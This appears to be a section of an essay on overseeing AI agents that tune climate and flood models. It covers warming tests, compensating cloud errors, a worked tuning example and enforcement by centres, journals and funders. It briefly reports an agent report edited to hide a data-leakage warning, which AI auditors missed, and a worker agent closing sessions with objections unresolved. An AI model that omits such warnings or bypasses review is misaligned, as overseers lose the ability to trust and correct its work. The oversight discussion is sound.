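Some groups already keep more than one version of a model, as Elsaesser, van Lier-Walqui and colleagues did in *Using machine learning to generate a GISS ModelE calibrated physics ensemble (CPE)* (2025).

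Checking how the finalists respond to warming takes relatively little extra computing. The French search took 1,260 simulated years. Two ten-year runs for each of the nine finalists, one of them with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, add 180 years, or a seventh. Running every finalist through all the experiments of an international comparison would take far more computing. A centre could instead run two or three contrasting versions through the most important experiments.

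The 4 °C test is approximate. For the French model's released settings, it gave a sensitivity of 3.8 °C, while the standard method gave 4.6 °C. It also ranked the four finalists slightly differently from the standard method. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that they did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks in the Max Planck model, so those could be wrong even if their total is right.

The team should therefore look for cancelling errors in other ways. It can compare the amount, brightness and water content of clouds each separately with observations, region by region. It can also run each finalist with pre-industrial aerosols, which is how Stanford and colleagues exposed their false group of solutions.

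The timing of past warming can also help reveal compensating errors. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that a version of their model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling would have been colder than observed in the second half of the twentieth century. The two effects cancelled exactly in the simpler calculation earlier because it considered only the total warming.

A warmer test climate largely can't show whether a model's global response is right, because nobody has observed the correct response. For single processes, though, detailed simulations can supply a reference. In the legoESM experiments, three convection schemes became much less accurate as the sea surface warmed from 22 to 32 °C, while another improved. Even when the test can't identify the right finalist, it shows whether the targets have determined the response at all.

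### The record and the signature

Reviewers find more problems when they can see how a result came about. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether automated research projects contained certain flaws. The model was right 51 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, when it was given only the final paper, and 74 per cent of the time when it was also given the logs and code.

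Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper and gave eight human reviewers an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the full research record and an audit agent to search it, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The remaining 19 may include false alarms. The groups were very small, and the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the record and how much from the agent.

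A disorganized record helps much less. In another test, Queen and colleagues edited an agent's report to delete its warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three AI auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The record therefore needs the fields and index described in the previous section.

Some teams already keep much of this. legoESM automatically saves each run's full configuration, code version and the information needed to repeat it exactly. Mauritsen and Roeckner published their notes on the settings and feedback in each of their experiments.

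Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In CMIP-Forge, the worker agent could end a session with objections unresolved. Requiring a named scientist's approval would prevent that, as long as the software cannot release a model without it. The legoESM developers say the exchanges between agents and scientists slowed the work but largely improved its quality.

Approval may become a formality, especially when the agent's summary is persuasive. The scientist who signs off should therefore write a short statement of which finalists they rejected and why, which compensating errors they accepted, and which parameter values and error maps they examined. This doesn't guarantee good judgement, but it gives other experts something specific to dispute.

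### A worked case: closing a gap of 2 watts

Suppose a climate model absorbs 2 watts per square metre too much in a pre-industrial run, and its developers ask an agent to close the gap by adjusting cloud parameters. Without this adjustment, the model would end up about 2 °C too warm, by the rule of thumb that Hourdin and colleagues use for their own model (about 1 °C for each watt per square metre).

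The request is based on the assumption that clouds are the problem. Before the agent starts, the team should compare the energy entering at the top of the atmosphere with the heat reaching the surface. If the atmosphere model is losing 1.4 watts, about what Liang and colleagues found in theirs, only 0.6 watts is warming the surface. In that case, an agent that brought the balance at the top to zero would make the model drift cold.

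Suppose the team finds no such leak and sets the target, the number of years to average over and an allowed error of 0.03 in both cloud fraction and reflectivity. In the simple cloud model used earlier, the true cloud fraction is 0.60 and the true reflectivity is 0.40, so the clouds reflect 81.6 watts per square metre. The untuned model has the right cloud fraction but a reflectivity of 0.39, so its clouds reflect only 79.6.

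The table shows four settings that close the gap. The sensitivities are calculated assuming that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre and that λ is −1.0 in setting A.

| Setting | Cloud fraction | Reflectivity | Reflected sunlight (W/m²) | Cloud fraction lost with 4 °C of warming | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 81.6 | 0.02 | 3.7 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 81.6 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
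| C | 0.615 | 0.39 | 81.5 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 81.6 | 0.03 | 5.6 |

An agent that looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer A, which is correct, to B or D.

Setting B fails the process constraints because its cloud fraction is 0.12 too low, four times the allowed error. The agent therefore cannot use it for the global target.

Setting D passes those constraints, but two errors in its cloud formulas cancel under today's conditions. Convection mixes too little with the surrounding air, which leaves too little cloud, and clouds form at too low a humidity, which adds the missing cloud back. In the run with a warmer sea surface, D loses 50% more cloud than A, but that run can't show which setting is right. A held-back test might. A simulation of the last ice age would be a good one, since a sensitivity of 5.6 °C should produce much more cooling than one of 3.7 °C. Without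 such a test, the team should report both.

**Setting C** passes every check. It has slightly too much cloud, which makes up for clouds that are slightly too dim. Two watts is only about 2.5 per cent of the sunlight these clouds reflect, so a very small increase in cloud is enough to compensate, and it stays well within the allowed error. The harm to the projection is also small. A developer who later corrected the reflectivity to 0.40 would find the model reflecting 2 watts too much.

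Even setting A could be a compensated fit. If the missing reflection came from a haze that the equations leave out, the clouds were right before tuning, and all four settings make them wrong. A's reflectivity would be off by only 0.01, which none of these tests would detect. The scientist who approves the model should therefore record that the team closed the gap by adjusting the clouds but did not show that clouds had caused it.

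### Matching the duties to the use

Applying all eight requirements to every trial run would waste effort and encourage people to ignore them. The requirements should increase with the harm a wrong model could do.

| Use | Minimum duties |
|---|---|
| Exploratory run | A separate program computes the score and saves the log. The team labels the model as exploratory. |
| Research on today's climate | The team also fixes the targets in advance, constrains processes first, holds back evidence, reports near-equal settings and publishes the record. |
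| Flood warnings | The team also tests the height and timing of flood peaks on held-back floods, including some larger than any used in tuning. A named hydrologist approves the model. |
| Climate projections | All eight requirements apply, with tests in a warmer climate, with different aerosols and, where possible, against a past climate. |

Lamb makes a similar distinction for formulas that agents write. If a formula will go into a model used for weather forecasts or climate decisions, she asks for independent review, automatic tests of conservation and stability, and evaluation under conditions outside the training data.

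Exploratory models can easily end up in serious use. A group may tune a river model as an experiment, find that it works well and start consulting it during storms. The stricter rules require a group to set its targets before tuning, so this group should tune the model again under those rules.

Delaying a new flood model can also do harm when the existing one is poor. A forecasting service could run both models over several floods and compare them before relying on the new one. This would also provide evidence that nobody could have used in tuning, because the floods would happen afterward.

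### Who could enforce the requirements

Modelling centres are in the best position to start overseeing these agents because they control the computers. A centre can prevent an agent from accessing the final evaluation, reject parameter values outside the agreed limits and block a release that nobody has approved. But it would be checking its own work, often under pressure to deliver a model on time.

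Luo and colleagues recommend that **journals** and conferences require and actively audit the logs and code from research that AI systems carry out. However, a journal receives the work only after it is finished, and a river model can go into use without any article about it.

CMIP has the most direct influence over climate projections, because it already makes documentation a condition for publishing data. Its form could include a question about whether an agent tuned the model, with a link to the record. Hourdin and colleagues want a substantial redesign of CMIP so that it captures the uncertainty from tuning. Having groups publish two versions of a model, as suggested earlier, would be a modest step in that direction, though smaller centres might struggle to run the extra simulations.

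**Funders** could pay for those simulations and for shared reference cases, and require grantees to publish the tuning record. They have little influence over a model once the grant ends.

Of these bodies, only the centre itself would necessarily see a flood model before it went into service. The agency that issues flood warnings should refuse any flood model that comes without a record and a named hydrologist's approval.
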